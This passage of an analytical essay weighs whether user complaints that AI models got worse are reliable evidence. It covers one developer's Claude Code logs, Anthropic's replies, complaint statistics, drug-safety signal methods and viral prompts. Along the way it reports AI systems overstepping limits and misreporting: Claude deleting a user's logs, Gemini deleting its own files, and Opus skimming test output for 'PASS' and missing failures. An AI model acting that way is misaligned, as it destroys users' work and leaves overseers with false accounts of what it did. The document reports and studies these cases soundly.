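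The rise in interrupts probably reflects both real failures and closer supervision. After March 8, Vanik gave up on parallel sessions and went back to supervising one at a time, by this account because the agents were failing. Someone watching an agent has many more chances to press Escape than someone who has left it alone for half an hour, and is quicker to press it after a week of bad results.

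Part of the increase in the other rates comes from the denominator. When Claude reads less, it makes fewer tool calls for the same amount of editing, so anything counted per 1,000 tool calls goes up even if nothing else changes. Edits made up 7.1% of tool calls in the good period and 15.4% in the degraded one. For "simplest", the number of uses per edit is therefore

$$\frac{2.7}{71} \approx 0.038 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{4.7}{154} \approx 0.031$$

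Measured per edit, Claude used the word less often in the degraded period. Reversals rose by less than a fifth instead of more than doubling, and interrupts still tripled. Edits are an imperfect unit too, since a struggling agent may edit the same lines five times, but a finding that changes direction with the choice of denominator is weak evidence.

Vanik wrote that Claude had deleted the January logs, so the baseline also lacks much of the work from the month when the model performed as expected. The remaining baseline covers two weeks, nearly all in February, when by Vanik's own account performance was already starting to decline. The logs may be incomplete even for those two weeks. Vanik says the agents' work added 191,000 lines of code in one weekend of the good period, which would average more than 150 lines for every recorded edit or rewrite.

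Finally, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the analysis from logs of its own work, and ended it with "Please give me back my ability to think." Several people on Hacker News enjoyed the irony of a user relying on a model to document its own unreliability. The model's authorship has little effect on simple counts, because a script that counts file reads gives the same number whoever wrote it, but it makes the interpretation less trustworthy. The analysis confidently explains each measure in terms of shallow thinking, and the arithmetic slips suggest that Vanik didn't check the text closely before publishing it.

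### Anthropic's reply

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on GitHub and copied the reply to Hacker News under the name bcherny. Cherny thanked Laurenzo for the careful analysis but disputed its central claim. Cherny said the thinking was hidden from the display because most people don't look at it, and that hiding it saved the time needed to summarise it but did not affect how much the model thought. Someone analysing saved logs would find the text missing and might conclude that the thinking had gone too.

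Cherny did offer two causes for the February drop. On February 9, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code had switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think instead of using a fixed budget. In early March, Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort to medium. Users could reverse both changes in their settings.

The part about the display fits Vanik's own estimates, in which thinking was slightly longer after the text disappeared than just before. The date of the switch to adaptive thinking also fits, because the baseline of 2,200 characters ends on February 8. The effort change came too late to explain anything in February. Vanik's sessions may also have moved to Opus 4.6 when it launched, a possibility neither side pursued. If they did, the comparison between early February and March partly compares two models.

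Vanik replied to bcherny's post as "noxa" and rejected the explanation, saying that the problem had persisted "with max effort on, adaptive thinking disabled", so neither default could be responsible. Vanik accused Anthropic of quietly cutting subscribers' thinking to about a tenth, varying it with server load, and hiding the thinking text so that nobody would notice. The objection to Cherny's explanation would be strong if those settings were in place throughout, but Vanik didn't say when they had been applied. A cut to a tenth is also much larger than the one in the analysis, where thinking fell to about a quarter.

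Some hours later, Cherny read five sessions sent in by another user and conceded that the default effort level wasn't to blame, since all five had run at high effort. The turns in which adaptive thinking had allotted no reasoning were the ones in which Claude had invented facts, including a version number and a list of software packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny recommended switching adaptive thinking off while the team investigated. One user reported a huge improvement from doing so, but the user who had sent the sessions soon reported more poor results.

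Those five sessions support Vanik's general idea that too little thinking produces bad work, but they don't show that this happened in Vanik's own sessions. More support came on April 23, when Anthropic traced users' reports to three changes in its products. One was the lower effort setting. Another was a bug, introduced on March 26, that Willison (2026) singled out because it kept discarding Claude's earlier thinking. The bug falls within Vanik's late period, when interrupts were most frequent. But neither the setting nor the bug can explain why Claude was reading fewer files by mid-February. Adaptive thinking, the new model and Vanik's changing workload all remain possible explanations for that, and the published figures can't separate them.

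### Thinking rationed by server load

The accusation of rationing was plausible because Anthropic was openly rationing how much people could use Claude. On March 26, it announced that subscribers would use up their session limits faster on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, to manage growing demand. VentureBeat (2026) reports that the company expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. This does not show whether Anthropic also rationed how deeply Claude thought. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic denied on April 11 that the company degrades its models to serve demand better.

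Vanik's analysis tests whether load determined the length of Claude's thinking by sorting thinking blocks by hour of day. If it did, Claude should have thought less during working hours. After March 8 it thought more, with an estimated median of 589 characters between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. Pacific time and 485 in the evening and at night. The analysis acknowledges that this counts against the hypothesis, but interprets the evening dips as a sign of heavy internet use at home. Under that interpretation, a dip at almost any busy hour would count as support.

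It also argues that thinking had become more erratic. Before March 8, the longest hourly median signature was 2.6 times the shortest, and afterward it was 8.8 times the shortest. But the second figure comes from 1 a.m., an hour with only 13 blocks. Without that hour and 6 a.m., which has 50 blocks, the ratio is 2.6 again. In Anthropic's own peak window, from 7 to 10 a.m., the medians lie between 441 and 647 characters, neither the lowest nor the highest of the day.

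None of this rules out rationing, since Vanik may have given Claude harder problems at some hours than at others. A better test would send the same prompts with the same settings through a subscription and the API at fixed times of day. One reader of Vanik's reply on Hacker News asked whether Vanik had such a comparison. The evidence published so far gives no good reason to believe that load determined how much Claude thought.

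Logs are more reliable evidence when they record the effect of a setting directly, because the user doesn't have to infer anything about the model's inner workings. VentureBeat describes another GitHub complaint from the same weeks, in which the user seanGSISG examined nearly 120,000 requests from two machines. Claude Code temporarily stores earlier parts of a session to avoid processing them again, and seanGSISG found that the storage time had apparently dropped from an hour to five minutes in early March. Anthropic's Jarred Sumner confirmed that the company had intentionally made a change on March 6, and disputed only that it made things worse for users.

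### How the analysis became "67% dumber"

On April 7, the developer Om Patel told followers on X that someone had "actually measured" how much "dumber" Claude had become, and put the drop at 67%. According to VentureBeat, the post helped spread the label "AI shrinkflation", which means paying the same price for a weaker product. Screenshots of the GitHub complaint followed on April 11, and a day later a disputed retest on the BridgeBench benchmark gave people another number to share.

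The 67% figure matches one result in Vanik's analysis, the fall in median thinking length from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February. It describes how much text Claude produced before acting in one person's sessions. Measuring how much dumber a model has become would require giving it the same tasks on both dates and counting how many it solved. A model could produce two-thirds less thinking text because it stopped thinking at length about trivial steps, and still solve as many problems as before. It could also fail badly because it skipped one crucial check, with little change in the median.

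By the time Fortune (2026) covered the backlash on April 14, many developers were reporting ignored instructions, inappropriate shortcuts and more mistakes on complex work. These complaints resemble what Vanik described. Some of these users must have noticed the problems on their own, but others had spent a week reading that Claude was measurably worse, so it is hard to treat their reports as independent confirmation.

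Other figures also came to sound more impressive as people repeated them. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) repeats that Claude needed 80 times as many requests in March as in February for roughly the same human effort. Vanik's table shows 1,498 requests in February and 119,341 in March, but the February request count must be far too low. The table also shows 5,608 prompts from Vanik that month, nearly four for every request, although each prompt should have needed at least one request. Vanik was also running many more agents in March.

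Agent Hypervisor also reports a 642% increase in how often the model used the word "simplest", but that percentage comes from a different table, which counts words in Vanik's own prompts. Given the number of words in those prompts, it corresponds to a rise from 4 uses to 19.

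## Collecting complaints

Few users keep logs as thorough as Vanik's. Most people who think a model has got worse just say so on Reddit or Hacker News, in a tool's bug tracker on GitHub, or on the provider's forum. A typical thread on OpenAI's forum, *Codex is rapidly degrading*, began in autumn 2025 when a user wrote that about two-thirds of tasks in the web version of Codex now hung or failed. Some people replied with little more than "Me too." Others complained about slowness, new usage limits, the Codex extension for a code editor, or older models such as GPT-4o. One contributor, for whom Codex worked "insanely well", asked the others which model and version of the tool they used, how big their projects were, and whether tasks hung or produced bad code. Later replies gave none of this information. Finally, a staff member wrote that the Codex team had received the feedback.

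Anyone who counted those replies as reports of one fault would be adding up complaints about several products.

### What the counts contain

GitHub issues tend to be more detailed, because people who file them want something fixed. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined 200 issues each from Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, including the comments, to develop categories that were then applied to the remaining issues. The study recorded symptoms separately from root causes, because a symptom such as "it ignores my instructions" could result from a fault in the model, the harness or the user's own files. Even a complete count of issues can't show how often a tool fails, because it doesn't include the times the tool worked.

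AI Productivity's *New Site Tracks Whether Claude Code and GitHub Copilot Are Getting Worse* describes diditgetdumber.com as a collection of community reports about declining quality in coding tools, and calls it "early and thin on data". If the site received ten reports about a tool on Monday and thirty on Tuesday, the tool might have got worse, or somebody might have shared a link to the site.

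*Introducing: Code Canary* (Benenson, 2026) presented Code Canary as a public alternative to Anthropic's private user surveys. Developers install a small program that prompts them after each coding session to report whether the agent completed the task, how good the code was and how many corrections it needed. The site can then calculate a failure rate by dividing failed sessions by rated sessions. Because the prompt also appears after good sessions, developers don't have to be annoyed to respond. They can still ignore it when they are busy, and the people who install such a program probably already suspect that quality varies. The prompt may also miss sessions that crash, because it appears when a session ends.

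Researchers who study Reddit usually measure complaints as a share of posts. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 posts written in 20 Reddit communities between October 2022 and December 2025. They used a language model to label the attitude of each post that mentioned a single AI system. On 150 posts that people had also labeled, the model's agreement with the majority label was 0.82 out of 1. Overall, the model labeled 38% of posts negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral. Because the 38% is a share of posts rather than uses, it could be high even if nearly all uses go well.

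The trends in that study suggest that the mood on Reddit is not a reliable measure of model quality. From late 2022 to late 2025, the negative share of posts about OpenAI rose from 27% to 46%, even though its models improved a great deal. For Anthropic, the negative share fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025.

Shorter comparisons around a model's release are more informative, but they mix several kinds of grievance. After GPT-5 came out, the negative share for OpenAI rose by 10.3 percentage points. More users wrote that performance had declined, but many were also angry that OpenAI had taken away GPT-4o, which some regarded as a companion. After DeepSeek released R1, the negative share rose by 16 points, while the number of posts about DeepSeek alone jumped from 119 to 2,253. Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute much of the negativity to newcomers who couldn't get access to the overloaded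 service. Among Anthropic's releases, only Claude 4.1 coincided with a rise in the negative share, of 6.4 points. It came out in August 2025, when the bugs that Anthropic later confirmed began to affect users, so some of those posts may record a real fault.

*Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) draws on a broader collection of 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments from 51 Reddit communities up to June 2025. A language model sorted the problems that users described into seven categories of risk, and its choice matched the human consensus for 87% of a 200-item sample. Failures of validity and reliability, such as wrong answers, were the most common. Declining performance over time was only a small theme, which suggests that "it got dumber" makes up a modest part of users' complaints. However, the study collected top-ranking posts, so its sample favors complaints that other readers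 liked.

### Bad luck among a million users

A popular model will produce thousands of users with a convincing story of decline even if nothing about it has changed. Suppose that 2% of tasks fail badly, that failures are independent, and that a million users each run 20 tasks in a week. The probability that a particular user sees three or more failures is

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{20}{k}(0.02)^k(0.98)^{20-k} \approx 0.0071$$

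so about 7,000 people will have had such a week. The average user will have had 0.4 failures.

To many of the 7,000, the model will also seem to have just changed. A user has a 67% chance of getting through 20 tasks without a bad failure, so about 4,700 of them will have had none the week before. They will correctly remember that the model did well last week and failed three times this week. If one in a hundred of the 7,000 writes a post, there will be 70 posts, enough for a long and angry thread. For most of these users, the model will then seem to recover, and some may conclude that the provider quietly fixed it after reading their complaints.

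A real decline in the model would increase the number of users with three or more failures, to about 21,000 if the failure rate rose from 2% to 3%. But that would also happen if the rate stayed at 2% and the number of users tripled. A provider knows how many people use the model and how many tasks they run, so it can distinguish the two cases, but someone reading the thread usually can't.

Real failures also cluster. If a model handles a programming library badly, a developer who uses that library all day will see repeated failures, so the true number of very unlucky users is probably higher than 7,000. Their complaints would accurately describe what the model does in their work, but wouldn't be evidence that it had changed.

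### Why complaints can rise when quality doesn't

Satisfied users have little reason to post. Suppose that one user in ten is unhappy with a model, and that unhappy users are ten times as likely to write about it as everybody else. Slightly more than half of the posts would then be negative, even though 90% of users are content. This self-selection always distorts the level of complaints. It also distorts the trend if something changes people's willingness to post, such as a new forum thread that makes complaining easier.

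Heavy users run into more failures because they make more attempts. At a failure rate of 2%, someone who runs 200 tasks a week will see about four failures a week, while someone who runs ten will see about one every five weeks. Heavy users are also more likely to belong to communities where people discuss these failures. Even on a site that anybody can use, they can contribute a disproportionate share of the data. On Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes analyzed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026).

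A viral post gives people an explanation for failures they would otherwise have shrugged off. In April 2026, BridgeMind, which runs the BridgeBench benchmark, posted that Claude Opus 4.6 had dropped from second place to tenth in a retest. It called this proof that Anthropic had "nerfed" the model, gamers' slang for deliberately weakening something. According to VentureBeat, the post became one of the main bases for the wider case against Anthropic. Readers who later got a bad answer could call it nerfing and knew where to report it. Complaints written before such a post spread are therefore better evidence, particularly if they describe the same specific fault in different words.

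Users also give models harder work as they learn to trust them. If a model fails on 1% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, a user who gives it 10% hard tasks will see a failure rate of 1.9%. If the share of hard tasks rises to 30%, the failure rate nearly doubles, to 3.7%, even though the model hasn't changed. Vanik went from running a few sessions at a time to running ten or more. The user who started the Codex thread had written over 300,000 lines of code with the tool in August, and more than a month later could not get it to isolate one persistent bug. If those lines belonged to one project, Codex was now searching for bugs in a far larger program than at the start.

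A user's own setup changes too. Claude Code reads standing instructions from files called CLAUDE.md, and developers add to these files whenever something goes wrong. Over time the instructions may contradict each other. In September 2026, de6u99er complained in the Hacker News thread *Is it just me, or has Claude Opus gotten worse recently?* that Claude kept ignoring such rules. In most of the replies, users agreed that something had got worse. But dirkk0 wrote that Claude worked "better than ever", and that an earlier decline had turned out to come from a conflict between dirkk0's own local and global CLAUDE.md files.

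Usage limits make each failure use up part of a fixed allowance, so a user who has to repeat a task three times uses three times as much of it. The first poster in the Codex thread wrote that two-thirds to three-quarters of their allowance went on cleaning up Codex's mistakes, just when new limits had reduced how much work it covered. Limits also make secret cost cutting seem more plausible, as they did to Anthropic's users in spring 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that much of the speculation that April was about whether Anthropic had scaled Claude back to save money or to free computing power for its Mythos model. Anthropic denied that Claude Code's lower effort setting was related to Mythos or a shortage of computing power.

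This kind of suspicion isn't irrational, but it can fit almost any evidence. One person in de6u99er's thread feared that Anthropic weakens a model just before releasing the next one. Another said that Claude gets worse a week or two after a release. New models arrive every few months, so many bad weeks will fall shortly before or after a release.

### Rising expectations

In September 2025, vintagedave started an *Ask HN* thread on Hacker News to ask whether Claude Code had become less useful. Another user, mattmanser, wondered whether it had simply "lost the wow factor". This was a reasonable guess, although Anthropic confirmed bugs that same month. To test the guess, people would have to judge the same model repeatedly over a long period without knowing which model it is.

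Chen and colleagues found such a test in old data from Chatbot Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, reads two answers and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Many of the models were fixed versions that their makers had promised not to change or had published for download. Chen and colleagues took 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed, and checked whether verdicts on the same pair changed over time.

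People became steadily more likely to vote that "both are bad". The share of these votes averaged 17.1% and, for the same pair of models, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs with plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But people's choices between the two answers hardly changed, and the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner was flat during 2024.

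Among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, the rise was 1.90 points a month, so it didn't come only from a change in who was voting. The later people arrived, the more likely they were to reject both answers in their first recorded vote, so newcomers must also have brought higher standards or asked for harder things. Dropping the most active 1% of voters barely changed the result.

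Harder prompts could also explain the rise. Chen and colleagues adjusted for the prompts' language, subject, labeled difficulty and length, and for whether the conversation continued, and the rise was still 1.57 points a month. It was 1.30 for easy, single-question prompts in English. The data didn't include the prompts' text, so people may have been asking for more in ways the labels didn't record. The study also didn't measure which other AI systems the voters had used. Models on the site improved almost in a straight line over the period, so the effect of better models raising people's standards would be hard to distinguish from the effect of anything else that grew steadily.

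Even so, this is good evidence that users can come to see an unchanged model as worse, but weaker evidence about any particular wave of complaints. A rise of 1.71 points a month is less than half a point a week, far too slow to explain why a forum fills with complaints over a few days, unless something raises expectations abruptly. A strong new rival might do that. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 5 points when one version of GPT-4o arrived on the site, but fell by 1.3 points when a new GPT-4 Turbo did. The votes also concern chat answers from 2023 and 2024, while many complaints in 2026 are about agents that work on large projects for hours.

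The drift was similar across models, so Chen and colleagues estimated how much harsher voters became each month from pairs that didn't include a given model, and subtracted this from the verdicts on that model. This reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A provider could do something similar by keeping an old, fixed model in its user surveys. If ratings of the current product fell faster than ratings of the old model, rising expectations alone probably wouldn't explain the decline.

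### What drug safety learned

For decades, drug regulators have worked with reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients, without knowing how many reports are missing. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* cites an estimate that between 78% and 99% of side effects in France went unreported from 1997 to 2002. A regulator's database also doesn't record how many people took a drug without trouble.

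One answer is to compare the mix of complaints instead of their number. The proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, is the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular reaction, divided by the same share for other drugs. In an invented example, a database holds these reports:

| | Muscle pain | Any other reaction | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

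Writing *a* and *b* for the two counts in the first row and *c* and *d* for those in the second, the formula, which *Retrospective Side Effect Profiling of the Metastatic Melanoma Combination Therapy Ipilimumab-Nivolumab* gives in an equivalent form, is

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}=\frac{40/1000}{1000/100000}=4$$

Muscle pain makes up four times as large a share of reports about Drug A as of reports about other drugs. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* lists the usual conditions for calling this a signal: a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what one would expect if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. Here it is about 87, so Drug A qualifies. A signal is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean that people who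 take Drug A are four times as likely to get muscle pain.

The PRR is robust to a general increase in reporting. If Drug A becomes twice as popular, or publicity doubles all reports about it, both numbers in its row double and the PRR stays at 4. Publicity about one reaction can distort the PRR, because a newspaper story about muscle pain would add reports to just one cell.

Someone could build the same table for AI models, with "ignores instructions" in place of muscle pain. Complaints imitating a viral post would then produce false signals, as the newspaper story would. Many complaints about something else could also hide a real signal. If 1,000 angry users of Model A posted about usage limits, the share of its complaints that were about ignored instructions would fall from 4% to 2%, and the PRR from 4 to 2. The method would also miss a general loss of quality, which is what users most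 often allege. If a model got worse at everything and every kind of complaint doubled, the ratio wouldn't change.

Social media posts might warn regulators about drug safety problems earlier than formal reports do, and a project called WEB-RADR tested this idea on a large scale. *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection* (Caster, Dietrich and colleagues, 2018) studied 75 drugs using millions of Twitter and Facebook posts from March 2012 to March 2015 and, for comparison, formal reports from the same period in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database. The study checked both sources against safety problems that experts had already validated.

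Caster and colleagues mainly measured the probability that a method ranks a real problem above a false one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On the larger set of 200 validated problems, social media scored between 0.47 and 0.53, and VigiBase between 0.64 and 0.69. At best, social media gave early warning of 31 of the 200 problems (16%), and VigiBase gave early warning of 66 (33%). They concluded that broad monitoring of social media performed poorly and should not displace other safety work.

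*The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a 2024 review of 60 later studies, objects that WEB-RADR recognized side effects mostly by matching strings of text, which was crude even at the time. A modern language model would surely understand the posts better, but it couldn't correct for who writes them. *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?* (Duh, Cremieux and colleagues, 2016) compared reviews on AskaPatient with reports to the American regulator. For the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, the reviewers were on average ten years younger than the patients in the official reports. Of the pain the reviewers described, 2.5% counted as serious, compared with 38.2% in the official reports.

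Complaints about AI models are harder to interpret than drug reports for three reasons. Providers can change a model without changing its name, so two complaints about one model may concern different software, whereas a drug's composition stays the same from month to month. Regulators can use sales or prescriptions to estimate how many people take a drug, but AI companies don't publish detailed usage figures. WEB-RADR had 200 validated problems to check against, while AI providers have published too few confirmed faults for anyone to calculate a comparable score for complaints about AI.

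A developer who has saved the prompt, files and settings can rerun a failed task a hundred times in an afternoon to see how often it fails, which a doctor can't do with a patient's reaction to a pill. If the provider still offers both the old and new models, the developer can run the task on each.

### What complaints catch that tests miss

Complaints are almost free to collect, and they come from uses that test designers didn't anticipate. Benenson argues that benchmarks measure performance "in a vacuum" and that working developers will be the first to notice when a tool gets worse. That is plausible, and Willison judged that the complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 were "grounded in real problems". Benenson also calls developers' ratings the most reliable signal available, which is harder to accept because so many things can distort them.

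Complaints are most useful for finding faults that are rare and severe. *The Use of Social Media in Detecting Drug Safety–Related New Black Box Warnings, Labeling Changes, or Withdrawals* explains that clinical trials are usually too small to find very rare reactions. If a reaction affects one person in 10,000, a trial with 10,000 people has only a 63% chance of including a case. Tests of AI models have the same limitation. If an agent deletes the wrong files once in 100,000 tasks, a test with 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of catching it. A million users who run 20 tasks each will encounter the fault about 200 times. Even at the lowest reporting rate in the French estimates, they would report about two of those cases.

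One report with logs that others can check is enough to prove that the agent can delete the wrong files, even though two such reports would be invisible in a count of negative posts. Patients' posts about drugs also seem to be most useful for finding unexpected problems. *Descriptions of Adverse Drug Reactions Are Less Informative in Forums* found that forum posts contained less detail than reports in the French official database but described more unexpected reactions.

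A complaint's usefulness depends mainly on how specific it is. In de6u99er's thread, one person wrote that Claude had become "condescending, robotic", which is hard to check. A user, ghoul2, wrote that since version 4.8, Opus had avoided reading the full output of its tools. According to ghoul2, it would run a set of tests, search the output for "PASS" and so miss the four tests that had failed. Anyone with access to versions 4.7 and 4.8 could check this claim by giving both the same project with four failing tests, repeating the task fifty times and counting how often each version noticed the failures.

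## Viral prompts and shared jokes

A viral prompt is a complaint that anyone can check in under a minute. Someone posts a ridiculous answer from a chatbot, and other people ask theirs the same question and post the answers. After enough matching screenshots, people move from saying "it gave a silly answer" to saying "these models can't reason". Supporting that broader claim requires a failure rate, which screenshots don't provide. For a few famous prompts, though, someone later ran the question many times.

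### The car wash question

In early 2026, a Mastodon user called Kevin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 meters away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The post reached Hacker News, where it drew 1,499 points and 943 comments, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026).

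The largest rerun came from Opper, a company that routes requests to many models. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes giving each model the question with no system prompt and making it choose "drive" or "walk" and state a reason. On one try each, 11 of the 53 chose driving. On ten tries each, five chose it every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three Gemini models), 33 never did, and 15 gave mixed answers. The single try had made some models look better than they were and others worse. Perplexity's Sonar passed at first by arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food pollutes, then used the same argument to recommend walking ten times in a row. GLM-4.7 failed its single try and then passed six out of ten.

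Opper also asked 10,000 people the question, and 71.5% chose driving. Many of the others probably tapped a button without thinking, so their answers don't show that they misunderstand car washes. A model's wrong answer isn't proof of missing knowledge either. In Jo's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking in all 20 runs without a system prompt. When Jo followed up with a leading question about how the car would get washed, it corrected itself 95% of the time.

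*The Model Says Walk* (2026) looked for the cause by changing one part of the question at a time and measuring how strongly seven models leaned toward walking or driving. Hiding or contradicting the distance moved all seven toward driving, while changes to the goal had smaller and inconsistent effects. As the distance grew, the models shifted from walking to driving much as they did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need to bring the car made them favor driving more at every distance, but their answers still depended on distance, which should hardly matter for a car wash. A model that relies on distance will still be right when the car wash is far away. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a poll that put the car wash 8,500 meters away, 44 of 46 votes were for driving, and Amazon's Nova Lite gave the length of the walk as its reason.

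Instructions can greatly change the result. Sonnet 4.5 passed 17 of 20 runs when Jo told it to write down the situation, task, action and result before answering, but only 6 when Jo told it instead that the car was parked in the driveway. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Sonnet 4.6 passed all 100 runs with the four-step instructions alone. With the same instructions inside each of two longer prompts like those used in products, it passed 0 of 20 and 6 of 20.

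Results for later models are mixed. hardprompts' *car wash walk or drive* tested eight models from 2026 four times each. Five, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed every time, while GPT-5.4, Grok and DeepSeek recommended walking. In Opper's poll of 35 models, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving.

### The seahorse emoji

No phone has ever had an official seahorse emoji, though many people remember one. Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026) notes that Unicode, the body that standardizes emoji, declined a proposal for one in 2018. In September 2025, the X user @arm1st1ce posted a conversation in which ChatGPT, then running GPT-5, kept responding as if the emoji existed. A week later, the same user posted Gemini's answer from a Discord server, which included the line "I am a prison for emojis." A copy on Reddit got more than 18,000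 upvotes, according to Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji*. Whoever set up the Discord bot may have given it a personality, so the line may not be typical of Gemini.

The ChatGPT post prompted SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*. An early release asked six models, not including GPT-5, about the emoji ten times each. Other models judged the 60 answers on questions such as whether the model insisted that the emoji exists, and the site combined the verdicts into a "delusion score". The score mixes several kinds of mistake, so it can't be read as a failure rate.

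*The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) summarizes an explanation by the programmer Theia Vogel. Vogel used the logit lens, which shows what a model would output if it stopped partway through its computation. In the late stages, the models had formed something like "seahorse" plus "emoji". The last step has to turn this into a token, but no such token exists, so the model outputs the nearest match, perhaps a horse or a tropical fish. It then continues from a text containing the wrong animal, and may repeatedly apologize and try again.

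The model starts from the false premise that a seahorse emoji exists, so Spicker goes too far in arguing that its knowledge of the world is correct and only its vocabulary falls short. Vogel, quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* (2025), suggests that models may have picked up this premise from people who believe it, or generalized from the many other sea creatures that do have emoji.

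When asked directly, later models no longer seem to say that a seahorse emoji exists. In Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, all five models, including GPT-5.4, answered no. Asking a model to type the emoji and then confirm that it did so is a harder test. When Opper tried this with four models of the GPT-5 family, two answered yes, one of them after typing a unicorn. GPT-5.4 wasn't one of the four, so it might have answered correctly.

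### Gemini's self-loathing

In June 2025, a screenshot on X showed Gemini calling itself a fool after a coding session went wrong. Gemini then deleted the files it had written, according to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself*. In another user's session, which spread that August, PC Gamer counted 86 repetitions of "I am a disgrace". Logan Kilpatrick of Google called this an "annoying infinite looping bug". Google told Ars Technica that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that the company had already shipped partial fixes (*Google Gemini struggles to write code*).

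Companies rarely report how common the behavior in a meme is. Google did, but it gave only an upper limit and didn't define "traffic". If Gemini handled 100 million requests a day, for example, that limit would allow up to a million affected requests.

A looping bug doesn't explain why the repeated sentence is about being a disgrace. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, tested whether Google's models were unusually prone to this kind of language. The research came out of a fellowship program at Anthropic, a competitor of Google. They gave nine models unsolvable number puzzles and other questions, repeatedly told them their answers were wrong, and collected about 4,000 responses from each. Claude Sonnet 4 rated every response for frustration from 0 to 10. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, rescored 260 responses and was within one point of Claude's score on 78% of them.

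Google's open model Gemma 3 27B scored 5 or more in over 70% of the eight-turn conversations, compared with under 1% for every model from other developers. Gemini 2.5 Flash also fell into spirals of self-criticism, but it didn't descend into gibberish as Gemma did. The screenshots had reflected a real difference between Google's models and their rivals.

To find where the distress came from, Soligo and colleagues compared raw models, which only continue text, with the versions trained to act as assistants. The raw versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of distress. Assistant training reduced it in Qwen and OLMo but increased it in Gemma. The researchers then trained Gemma on 280 pairs of answers to prefer the calm answer in each pair over the frustrated one. This cut the share of highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3% without lowering Gemma's scores in mathematics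 or reasoning. The training was less effective at ending spirals than at preventing them. When the researchers started the retrained model partway through an extremely distressed reply, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more.

The explanation holds for Gemma and is plausible for Gemini. Google hasn't released Gemini's weights, so Soligo and colleagues couldn't compare its raw and trained versions. Their results also don't cover the Gemini models released since March 2026.

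### The winter break theory

In December 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy and was leaving tasks unfinished. Some guessed that it had learned from human writing that people slow down before the holidays, and that it got the date from its system prompt.

The developer Rob Lynch tested this by repeatedly giving GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task through the API, with a system prompt that set the date in either May or December. According to Lynch's post, which Willison (2023) reproduced, the 477 answers for May averaged 4,298 characters and the 477 for December averaged 4,086, about 5% fewer. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the date made no difference, was below one in four million.

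Others couldn't confirm the result. Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that Lynch's test assumes a bell curve, which the lengths of answers don't follow. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that Arawjo used a different test and found no significant difference. BestHub's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes another attempt with a p-value of about 0.089, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Neither result proves that the date had no effect, and Arawjo's objection isn't decisive, because Lynch's test is fairly reliable on skewed data when there are hundreds of answers on each side. But an effect as clear as the one Lynch reported should have been easy to reproduce with a similar number of answers.

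Even a confirmed effect would have explained little. Users were complaining about refusals and unfinished work, and an answer can be 5% shorter and still complete. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints without endorsing the theory. In a statement quoted in Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*, it wrote that the behavior "certainly isn't intentional" and that it was looking into a fix. The complaints may well have been accurate, with a cause unrelated to winter.

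### What screenshots leave out

People post the answer that made them laugh, and hardly anyone posts an ordinary one. Complaint threads have the same bias, but with a viral prompt thousands of people are trying for the same failure, so even a rare one will turn up. *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* describes asking GPT-4o for the height of a mountain 500 times. It gave the current figure 494 times and an outdated one six times, a failure rate of 1.2%. If 200 people each asked once, the probability that at least one of them would get the outdated figure is

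$$1-(1-0.012)^{200} \approx 0.91$$

Someone who encounters a rare fault could post a genuine screenshot of it, and readers couldn't tell the fault from one that occurs every time. A user can also get such a screenshot by regenerating the answer until it goes wrong, since readers don't see the discarded attempts.

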